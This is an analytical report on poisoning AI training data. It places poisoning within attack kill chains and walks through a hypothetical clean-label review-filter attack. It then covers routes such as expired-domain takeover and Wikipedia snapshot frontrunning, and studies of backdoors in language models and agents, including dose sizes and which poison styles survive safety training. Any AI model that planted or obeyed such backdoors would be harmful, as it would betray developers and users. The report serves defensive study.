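Initial Access is the closest ATLAS comes to giving training-data collection a position. Poisoned data on a public website can't affect a developer until the developer takes it in. For data from the web or someone else's dataset, that happens at collection.

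### What each chain means by poisoning

Other kill chains put poisoning in different places, partly because they are describing different events.

| Chain | Position of training-data poisoning | What happens there | Where the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, release 2026.07 | 2, 3 and 6 of 16 | The attacker publishes the data, the developer takes it in, and it changes the model | The trained model |
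| Nguyen | 5 of 7, "installation" | Analysts retune a classifier in response to the attacker's probes | The retuned classifier |
| NVIDIA | 2 of 5, "poison" | The attacker puts malicious input where a model will take it in | Conversations, memories, shared databases and agents' plans |
| Promptware | None | The attack begins when a deployed model reads malicious input | The assistant's memory and documents it retrieves ("persistence", 4 of 7) |

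Nguyen and MITRE give different numbers, but in both Nguyen's chain and ATLAS the attacker's data reaches the victim in third position, and the lasting change to the model comes a few positions later. Nguyen's attacker first sends borderline traffic at delivery, the third step, when the company can already record it and learn from it. The classifier changes for the worse at the fifth step.

NVIDIA's second position seems earlier, but its "poison" stage covers everything from preparing the malicious input to getting it into the system. NVIDIA doesn't list the lasting change to a trained model, which would fit best in its fourth stage, "persist". The promptware chain has no position for training-data poisoning because it starts with a model already in use.

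MITRE also separates preparation from effect for deployed systems. It puts writing content for a model to retrieve under Resource Development, and poisoning an AI agent's tools under Persistence. Kill chains for deployed systems could therefore differ in the same way on when poisoning happens, even though no training is involved.

### One attack on two timelines

This hypothetical case assumes that everything goes as the attacker hopes. A company is building a filter to catch fake product reviews. Its crawler copies reviews from shopping sites, and the company labels each review as fake if the site removed it and genuine if it is still up.

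The attacker sells fake reviews and wants to get them past the filter. In the autumn, the attacker learns about the crawler and the labels from the company's technical blog. They then train a small imitation of the filter on public reviews and use it to check that a filter can learn to treat an unusual phrase, "sturdy as a church pew", as a sign that a review is genuine.

In January the attacker posts a batch of honest reviews of real products, each containing the phrase. The sites have no reason to remove them. The crawler copies them in March, and the company correctly labels them as genuine, which makes this a clean-label attack. The company trains the filter in June, and the filter learns to treat the phrase as a sign of a genuine review. In October the attacker posts fake reviews containing the phrase, and the filter passes them.

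The table shows where each event falls for the developer, for the attacker in Lockheed Martin's seven steps, and in ATLAS.

| When | Event | Developer's stage | Attacker's step | ATLAS tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | The attacker studies the company, tests the phrase and writes the reviews | None yet | Reconnaissance and weaponization | Reconnaissance (1), AI Attack Staging (13) and Resource Development (2) |
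| January | The attacker posts the honest reviews | None yet | Delivery begins | Resource Development (2) |
| March | The crawler copies the reviews | Collection, the first stage | Delivery is complete | Initial Access (3) |
| June | The filter learns from the reviews | Training | Exploitation and installation | Persistence (6) |
| October | The attacker uses the phrase in fake reviews, which get through | Deployment | Actions on objectives | AI Attack Staging (13), then Impact (16) |

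Collection, the company's first step, completes the attacker's third. By March the attacker has been at work for months, but until then only on their own computer or on other people's websites. A company that spots the planted reviews in March can assume that the research and preparation have already succeeded, which matches the rule that Hutchins and colleagues drew from the phishing emails they studied.

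The reviews reach the company only at collection, when its own software brings them in, so delivery fits better there than in January, when the attacker posts them. One could argue that posting the reviews is like sending a phishing email, which completes the attacker's part. But an email goes to a chosen inbox, while a web page is collected only if a crawler visits it. If the company had crawled different sites that spring, the attack would have failed without anyone noticing.

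Training corresponds to installation. Until June, the company can remove the attack by deleting the reviews. Deleting them after June is like deleting the 2009 phishing email once the remote-access program is already on the computer. The company would have to retrain the filter or change what it has learned in some other way.

The comparison is imperfect. A remote-access program is a separate file, which a scanner might find and an administrator can remove, but the filter's learned tendency to accept reviews containing the phrase is part of the same parameters that let it recognise ordinary reviews. There is also no clear exploitation step, because the attacker relied on the normal training process and didn't need a software flaw that the company could patch.

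The attack also has no command-and-control stage. The phrase is a little like one, since it lets the attacker get a chosen result from a distance. But the attacker has no connection to the company's systems and learns whether the attack worked only by checking which reviews are still up on the shopping sites.

After posting the reviews in January, the attacker has nothing to do until October. The company's crawler and training software carry out the steps in between, so someone searching the company's logs from those months wouldn't find an intruder.

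In this case, NVIDIA's "poison" stage covers the events up to March. Nguyen's installation stage corresponds to June, when the model changes. MITRE has separate entries for January, March and June. The chains are consistent about what happens first and differ only in which event they call poisoning or how many events they list.

There is less evidence for the last part of the sequence than for the rest. MITRE rates Training Data Poisoning and compromise of the data supply chain as realized, but rates Poison AI Model and Insert Backdoor Trigger only as demonstrated. Real attackers have therefore tampered with training data, but by MITRE's ratings, planted triggers have so far been used only in exercises and demonstrations. Some real uses may have gone unrecorded, because a backdoor that works well is hard to notice.

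Collection is the delivery step only when the attacker leaves material for the developer to gather. Suppose the company paid an outside firm to label the reviews, and the attacker bribed someone there in April to mark some fake reviews as genuine. The crawler would have collected accurate copies of those reviews in March, and the harmful labels would arrive a month later. Or suppose the attacker broke into the company's storage in May and edited the reviews there. That would be an ordinary intrusion, with its own reconnaissance, delivery and installation, and the poisoning would come near the end of it. MITRE's entry on Training Data Poisoning covers both routes, since it includes data that arrives through the supply chain and data that an intruder changes after getting into the training system.

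Fake reviews that get through in October may still be online when the crawler returns the following March. The company would then count them as genuine and train its next filter on them, so the last step of one attack would become the delivery step of another. The gap between collection and use depends on how often the company retrains. Here the attacker has to wait from March until October to find out whether the phrase works. If the company retrained every week, the attacker could see which reviews survived and try a different phrase the next week.

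## How do attackers get material into training data?

The seller of fake reviews needed only an account on a shopping site, but the plan depended on the company's crawler happening to visit. Other routes into a training set require the attacker to control something else, such as an abandoned web address or a person who labels data, and some of these depend much less on chance.

| Route | What the attacker must control | Strongest evidence |
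|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | A website, or an account on someone else's | Real campaigns whose pages reached a public web archive |
| Addresses listed in a published dataset | A web address on the list | Researchers bought such addresses and counted the downloads, but poisoned nothing |
| Scheduled snapshots of a site anyone can edit | One page, for a short time | Researchers' calculations from past edits |
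| Datasets on sharing sites | An account on the site | Real attackers have uploaded malicious models, which is a different attack |
| Labelling services | A labeller, or the labelling firm's systems | Experiments with altered labels |
| Feedback from users | Ordinary user accounts | Real attacks, including the one on Microsoft's Tay |

In the clearest cases of real attackers changing what a model learns, they did so through user feedback. The precise figures on cost and reach come from researchers who showed that an attack was possible but did not carry it out. Propagandists publish many web pages apparently meant for AI systems, but the evidence that chatbots retrieve these pages in live searches is much stronger than the evidence that the pages have changed a trained model.

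### Web addresses that change hands

By 2023 researchers had written hundreds of papers on poisoning, most of which assumed that the attacker could already change the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker would gain that ability.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage the maintainers from handing out the images themselves. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses, and the images behind them would fill several hundred terabytes. A developer training on the dataset has to download the images, perhaps years after the maintainer compiled the list. By then an address may have a new owner, who can put a different picture there. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and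 the developer see different content at the same address.

The easiest addresses to take over are those on expired domains, which anyone can buy. The researchers looked up every domain in ten image datasets in May and August 2022 and counted the images on domains that had expired and were for sale. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between about 0.01% and 0.6% of the images, depending on the dataset. (The paper's main text gives a slightly higher range than its table.) For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The attacker can't change the captions, but the researchers' test on a private copy suggested that an attack could still succeed with far fewer than 40,000 images.

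Older datasets were more exposed. About 6.5% of the images in PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, were on expired domains, compared with 0.3% in the English part of LAION's 2022 collection. But even on the day COYO-700M was released, 30 August 2022, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the domains to expire.

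This attack works only if people still download the lists. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded requests to them for a year, returning a "not found" message to every request for an image. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for images in the dataset. By this strict test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

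To check whether someone had already tried the attack, Carlini and colleagues also searched for domains that had changed hands since each dataset's release and now served different images. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, for which they had the originals, they found one such domain, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they lacked the original images for that dataset and examined only a sample of its domains. This is fairly good evidence that nobody had used the attack on a large scale against those two datasets by 2022, but we can infer little from it about other datasets or later years.

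The researchers warned every maintainer. Six of the datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint that lets a downloader detect any change. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had recorded. But three large datasets that appeared in 2023, after the paper's first release, had no such hashes.

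The main lesson for a kill chain is that training-data collection can happen in two stages. The maintainer gathers addresses, and the developer later downloads the content at them. An attacker can therefore begin after the dataset is public. A developer who downloads the images in 2023 can't rely on the maintainer's 2021 inspection, however careful, without a way to check that the images haven't changed.

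### Edits timed to a snapshot

Attackers can poison training data taken from Wikipedia, even though volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, because developers generally train on snapshots instead of the live site. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the site and publishes complete snapshots instead, which for the English edition start on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a snapshot captures a malicious edit, the edit stays in that snapshot even after a volunteer corrects the page. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning poisoning, since the attacker makes the edit just before the snapshot so that it is captured before moderators can revert it.

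The attacker needs to know when the snapshot will reach a particular article. A full snapshot takes nearly a day, but the software processes articles in a regular order at a steady pace. By comparing old snapshots with Wikipedia's public record of edits, the researchers could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about half an hour. They allowed another half-hour for uncertainty about when earlier snapshots had reached it. They then measured how long volunteers took to undo edits between January 2021 and June 2022, and found that about 32% of reversals took more than an hour.

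From these figures they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They repeated the calculation for 35 other language editions and found that 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from about 1% to 25%. Smaller editions were often more vulnerable because their snapshots took less time and were more predictable. Developers training models in those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

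Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, so nobody knows how well the attack would work in practice. They call their estimate conservative, partly because it allows only one attempt per article, but they note that Wikipedia would probably ban or slow down anyone editing on that scale. An attacker targeting only a few obscure articles would face less resistance. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Carlini and colleagues recommend changes to how Wikipedia makes its snapshots but don't report that Wikipedia adopted any of them.

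The attack can also get a malicious edit into a developer's training data even if Wikipedia's moderators remove the edit promptly by their own standards, so moderation may protect training data less than a developer might assume.

### Datasets and labels from other people

Smith and Ingram (2025) point out in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that most organisations can't afford to collect and label enough data themselves, so they use public datasets or buy data. Anyone can upload a dataset to a sharing site, but an attacker then has to persuade developers to use it, either by making it useful or by passing it off as one they already trust.

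Attackers have abused such sites. Smith and Ingram report that people found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and datasets, in early 2024, and more a year later. These models ran harmful code on the developer's computer when loaded, so the attack is closer to the malicious PDF of 2009 than to data poisoning, which depends on what a model learns. The incidents make poisoned datasets plausible, because they show that attackers will upload harmful files where developers look for free ones, but they don't show that anyone has used poisoned datasets successfully.

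Attackers can also work through labelling firms, changing the labels and leaving the examples unchanged, as with the bribed labeller of fake reviews. A developer who checked only the examples would miss the attack. Smith and Ingram cite work from 2023 in which researchers planted a backdoor by changing only the labels.

The evidence for this route is mostly experimental. MITRE rates compromise of the data supply chain as "realized", but one of the incidents it lists under that technique is the attack on Tay, which involved no outside supplier. The rating alone is therefore not evidence that anyone has bribed or hacked a labelling firm.

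### Feedback from users

Attackers added material directly to the training data of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day of its release in 2016. MITRE divides the attack into four steps. The attackers could reach Tay by messaging it on Twitter (AI Model Access). Tay used its conversations as training data, which let their material in (Initial Access). They repeatedly sent it racist and offensive language, which skewed its dataset (Persistence). Tay then began using such language with other people (Impact).

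The attackers' messages and Tay's replies were public, but the change in what Tay had learned is an inference from them. Tay had a "repeat after me" function that made it repeat whatever a user typed, so some of the offensive posts could have come from following a command, which requires no learning. MITRE's stronger evidence is that Tay also used offensive language unprompted with innocent users, which the repeat function can't explain. Even so, outsiders couldn't see how much of Tay's behaviour came from retraining and how much from the current conversation.

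The VirusTotal case depends more on inference because the visible evidence is the uploaded ransomware variants. Deliberate poisoning is a reasonable explanation for them, but the files alone can't show why someone uploaded them or whether any security product became worse at catching the ransomware. The case is therefore better evidence that attackers have tried poisoning than that it worked.

Feedback also lets an attacker see results quickly if the developer retrains often and with little review. Tay's attackers, for example, could send a message and read the reply.

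### The Pravda network

Public pages are the easiest route, and the best-known campaign to use them is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites unrelated to the newspaper Pravda. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the network had 150 sites, which republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder, a technology news site, cited an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one Pravda site.

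In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit group that studies disinformation, suggested that the network's intended readers were AI systems. Its researchers called this "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, they described the motive only as the network's "potential intent".

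The claim became famous the following month through NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots, tested on 15 false stories the network had spread since 2022, repeated them 33% of the time. They also reported that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

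Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning pages they find while answering. Some coverage turned this into a claim about training, including Meduza's headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), although the article quoted NewsGuard's original wording. The difference matters because blocking a site from live searches doesn't undo any training on it.

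Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*, 2025). In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, cited a Pravda site. Only four of these used the link to support a false claim, though about a third of the rest presented Pravda as one side in a set of "conflicting reports".

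All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, and none came from the three questions about well-known false claims that major news outlets had already debunked. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the problem is mainly "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mostly poor ones. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the chatbots, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

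Several things could explain the gap between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, didn't publish all its questions or its scoring rules, and counted some answers toward the 33% even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard also had a commercial interest, since it launched a service to protect AI companies from foreign influence operations around the time of its audit. But the Harvard study was small, and its authors call it preliminary. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, so the average also depends on the choice of chatbots.

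The data-void explanation doesn't rule out manipulation. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids, whether or not it looks for them. Alyukov and colleagues admit that they can't rule out a campaign aimed at such gaps, but reply that Pravda would then concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas it mass-translates almost everything. This is a fair argument against careful targeting, but a weaker one against a low-effort strategy of publishing everything and letting chatbots find whatever nobody else has covered.

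### Training or live search?

Neither audit could show whether the Pravda network had affected training. A chatbot's link to a page is good evidence that it found the page in a live search. But a model that learned a claim in training might repeat it without citing anything. It might also have learned the claim from another source, because the network mostly republishes claims from Russian state media.

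The best evidence on training comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The lab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The two audits took place in early 2025, so the chatbots they tested can have learned very little from Pravda pages in Common Crawl. Large developers also run their own crawlers, so the chatbots may have learned from Pravda pages collected that way, but live search is a much likelier explanation for what the audits found.

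Future models could be different, but 40,000 pages is at most one in 50,000 of the roughly two billion pages in a single Common Crawl release. DFRLab's prediction that the material will "almost certainly" skew later models' answers is too confident, because developers filter Common Crawl before training on it and the researchers had no suitable model for testing the prediction. They needed a large model without the additional training that turns it into an assistant, but the one they used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, has training data that ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed.

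DFRLab could still use that model to test older propaganda. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it could continue word for word, which would suggest that the article had been in its training data. The results varied widely:

- A January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, was in Common Crawl at least 17 times. The model reproduced it almost exactly.
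- A site belonging to Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation, had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. The model reproduced none of the text the researchers tried.
- Many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, were in the archive only as empty shells, because their text appears only after a browser runs a script and Common Crawl's software doesn't run scripts. Some press releases on Glassbridge sites loaded normally, and the model could reproduce one of them almost exactly.

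DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". The RT result shows that propaganda can get from a public website into a major model. But RT published the article openly for human readers, and nothing in the test shows that anyone planted it to influence AI. The model also reproduced the article when given its first sentence, which doesn't show that it would repeat the article's claims when a user asks a question. The Doppelgänger result shows that reaching a web archive doesn't guarantee reaching a model.

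Propaganda may also enter training data through other sites that cite it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia articles that cited Pravda sites as sources. A developer who excluded every Pravda site could still train on a claim that a Wikipedia editor had taken from one.

More recent audits again point mainly to live search. In 2026 the British think tank Demos tested models from five AI companies on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an organisation that the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin set up in 2021. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six of 3,000 answers supported or strengthened the claims, while 52% rejected them. Jauns.lv's *Krievija mērķtiecīgi “indē” mākslīgo intelektu*, a Latvian report on the same study, says that Demos studied material that models find in real time, and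 treats the poisoning of training data as a separate problem. The report's examples come from GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2, small models that may be easier to fool than the best current ones.

The German broadcaster NDR found a lower rate for Pravda itself. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that chatbots cited the network in answers to only two of NDR's 30 questions, although Pravda's German edition had published more than 800,000 articles in three years. Publishing a huge number of pages doesn't necessarily give a campaign much influence, even over live search.

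### Campaigns aimed at crawlers

Some people now poison training data openly, as a protest. In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to link to pages of deliberately corrupted data, hoping that AI companies' crawlers would follow the links. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reports that people who work on AI started the project to draw attention to how vulnerable models are. Much of the public information about them comes from an anonymous source. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* quotes an account in The Register, a technology news site, that says this person works for a major American technology company. The account adds that the project was inspired by research from Anthropic, an AI company, suggesting that a few malicious documents can be enough to poison a model.

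Poison Fountain divides the attacker's work in a new way, with organisers preparing the material (weaponization) and volunteers linking to it from sites that crawlers already visit (delivery). The organisers therefore don't need to build popular websites. But a public appeal for volunteers also reaches the companies under attack, which can look for the links and exclude the pages. The project's existence is evidence of intent and some organisation, but not that any model has become worse. Material can be collected in bulk and still leave no detectable trace in a model, as happened with Doppelgänger's pages.

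State-linked groups may be trying something similar in secret. The OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026) describes "Project 2026", in which the Social Design Agency, a company linked to the Kremlin, created thousands of fake websites and copies of Wikipedia. It lists the aims as manipulating search engines and chatbots and poisoning training data. The summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence of the agency's intent, and it doesn't establish whether any developer trained on the sites.

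Crawlers can also collect misleading pages that were not meant to poison a dataset. Schneier's *AI Data Poisoning* describes a feature from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, which sends unauthorised crawlers into a maze of realistic but irrelevant AI-generated pages to waste their resources without alerting their operators. If an operator is collecting training data and doesn't recognise the maze, those pages could end up in the dataset.

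## How much poisoned data is needed, and does its effect survive training?

When a crawler copies a poisoned page, the attacker has completed only delivery. The page still has to change what the model learns, and that change has to last through the rest of training, because most people use only the finished model. Researchers have tested both steps by poisoning their own models. Planting a simple behaviour can take surprisingly little text. The evidence on whether the behaviour survives further training is mixed, and two studies from 2026 suggest opposite answers.

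### A fixed number or a fixed share?

If an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, they have to write more as the dataset grows, so the largest models are the hardest to poison. Early experiments measured the amount of poisoned data as a percentage, including those in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024). But if the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, a larger dataset gives no protection and may even help the attacker by offering more places to put them.

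Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tried to tell the two apart in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The paper is probably the Anthropic research that inspired Poison Fountain. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing, so the larger models trained on far more clean text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set.

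Each poisoned document started with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

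The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The table shows what this total means for the smallest and largest models.

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training tokens, at 20 per parameter | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed if 0.0035% were the minimum share | 250 | About 5,400 |
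| Documents in a 0.1% dose | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |

Poisoning with 250 documents worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, even though the largest trained on nearly 22 times as much text. If the poisoned share of the training data were what mattered, the effect on the largest model should have been much weaker.

Souly and colleagues also varied the poisoned share directly, from 0.1% to 5%. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another test, they started from points about a quarter, half and nearly all of the way through training. Each time, the model learned the backdoor after about four batches of poisoned examples (a batch is the group of examples a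 model learns from in one step), so an attacker doesn't need to poison the data early in training.

One likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to make the model unlearn its response to the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution of the poisoned data.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) fits the same pattern, although it measures doses as shares of the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned, the smallest model's preference for the chosen company rose by 3 percentage points and the largest model's by 11.2. But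 the largest model trained on 20 times as much text, so its data contained about 520,000 poisoned tokens, compared with 26,000 for the smallest. With ten times the dose, or 260,000 poisoned tokens, the smallest model's preference rose by 9.5 points, close to the largest model's result.

The poisoned share does matter for an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much poisoning raised a model's perplexity on clean text. The relative increase was Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are fitted constants. In a simple, smooth theory a should be 2, because a small amount of poison shifts the parameters in proportion to ε, and near the best setting for clean text the damage grows with the square of the shift. A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage.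 In the experiments a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare but informative examples explain this, though they derive the effect in a simplified regression model and offer it only as a hypothesis for language models. Mixing in clean text should therefore help against a campaign like Poison Fountain if its aim is general damage, but it is a poor defence against a backdoor.

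The figure of 250 includes only documents that reach the training set. Graf and colleagues estimate that about 0.13% of pages in a web archive would accept an attacker's comment and then survive text extraction and filtering. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the data. The comments in their simulation averaged under 40 words, so 250 of them would also contain far less text than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used.

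### Poison in the fine-tuning data

The same rule seems to hold when the poison is in the fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They got a similar result when they used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to make the switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

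The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each example moves the model's parameters, and cutting it to a sixteenth on GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. On Llama, the order of the examples also mattered. Poisoned examples grouped at the start of fine-tuning mostly failed, because the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. About 100 poisoned examples grouped at the end were enough when the learning rate was constant, but they failed when it fell steadily towards the end of training.

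A few dozen poisoned examples can be enough in fine-tuning, compared with hundreds of longer documents in pre-training. But fine-tuning data is harder for an outsider to reach, since developers usually assemble it privately and check much of it by hand.

### Which behaviours survive safety training?

Zhang and colleagues were the first to follow poison from pre-training to a finished chatbot. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on good answers and trained them to prefer the better of two answers, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Both stages used clean data meant to make the models helpful and safe. The researchers planted four behaviours, each in separate models:

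- Producing gibberish after a trigger. This survived, and some models produced gibberish almost every time. It also survived at a dose of 0.001%.
- Repeating the text of a private prompt after a trigger. This survived too. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a hand-written attack.
- Favouring a product or a false fact, with no trigger. This survived on questions that the models had not seen in training.
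- Obeying harmful requests after a trigger. This did not survive. The trigger often made the models incoherent, but it didn't consistently make their answers more harmful.

The last result makes sense because the safety training taught the models to refuse harmful requests, the opposite of what the attacker wanted. It probably contained little about gibberish or which of two printers is better. Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, that their models weren't capable enough to learn such a complex behaviour. If so, a more capable model might keep it. An earlier experiment found that backdoors planted by fine-tuning, rather than pre-training, could survive safety training.

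The result for products and facts is the most relevant to propaganda and misinformation, because the poisoning affects anyone who asks about the subject. But the researchers only compared how likely the model was to give each of two prepared answers. A model can be more likely to give the false answer than the other one and still not give it often.

Nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough for a behaviour to survive safety training. Those documents, at 420,000 tokens, would make up about 0.0004% of the dataset that Zhang and colleagues used, and the lowest dose at which they saw gibberish output clearly survive was 0.001%. Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether their backdoors would last through realistic safety training.

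A smaller test on the models taught to switch to German suggests that those backdoors would not last. Training the models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, almost removed the backdoor from Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 of these examples were enough to bring the backdoor's success rate below 30%. However, this training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know what an attacker had planted might not think to include such examples.

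### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

The two 2026 studies disagree on this. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on clean chat and safety examples, then remeasured the planted preference. Before fine-tuning, a 0.1% dose of poison had raised the preference by about 19 points in both the smallest and the largest model. Afterwards, 7.4 points of the increase remained in the smallest model but only 2.6 in the largest. When the poison was plain text without labels marking questions and answers, no measurable effect remained in the largest model.

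Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the reverse. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The poison was meant to make the agents run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. In some models the trigger was made of characters that almost never occur in normal text, and in others it was ordinary text that could appear in a user's request. One style of poison imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, and the other stated the rule in ordinary prose as if it were a fact.

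All the later training used clean data. It consisted of fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in which the agent practised tasks and learned from the ones it got right. For a 0.1% dose of poisoned data, the table shows the percentage of test prompts on which the finished agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Trigger and style of poison | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
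|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, prose | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare characters, prose | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary text, conversations | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Rare characters, conversations | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single attempt, when the largest model ran the command 51% of the time in the best case for the attacker and 1.8% of the time with rare characters. The researchers defend their measure by arguing that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Results also varied a lot between repeated runs, and the 51.9% in the table is an average of three runs that ranged from 24% to 84%.

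Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose style works better because it teaches the model a belief, which it can apply in any format. Imitation conversations teach only a pattern of response, and later training on clean conversations may overwrite it. This could also explain why harmful compliance did not survive in the 2024 experiments, which used imitation conversations. However, gibberish planted the same way did survive.

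The trends may be opposite because the studies tested different behaviours. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat could easily disturb a mild preference with no trigger. Clean chat contains few examples of a specific trigger, so it provides little training signal to change a model's response to one. The two studies also used different later training, and their model sizes barely overlap. Extending either trend to models a hundred times larger would be a mistake.

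Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, which produced no successes at any of the three sizes. Their documents were about 200 tokens long, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text as the 250 in the 2025 study, and they had to plant a harder behaviour that would survive more training. The lack of successes may therefore not contradict the 2025 result. In a single run with 2,500 documents, which is closer to the earlier study's amount of text, the 4-billion-parameter agent executed the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare characters and on none without them.

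The results at the other small doses don't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters for this behaviour. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, success was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. If only the number mattered, these figures should be similar, but there was only one run at each size, and variation between runs could easily explain the differences.

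### What weakens a planted behaviour

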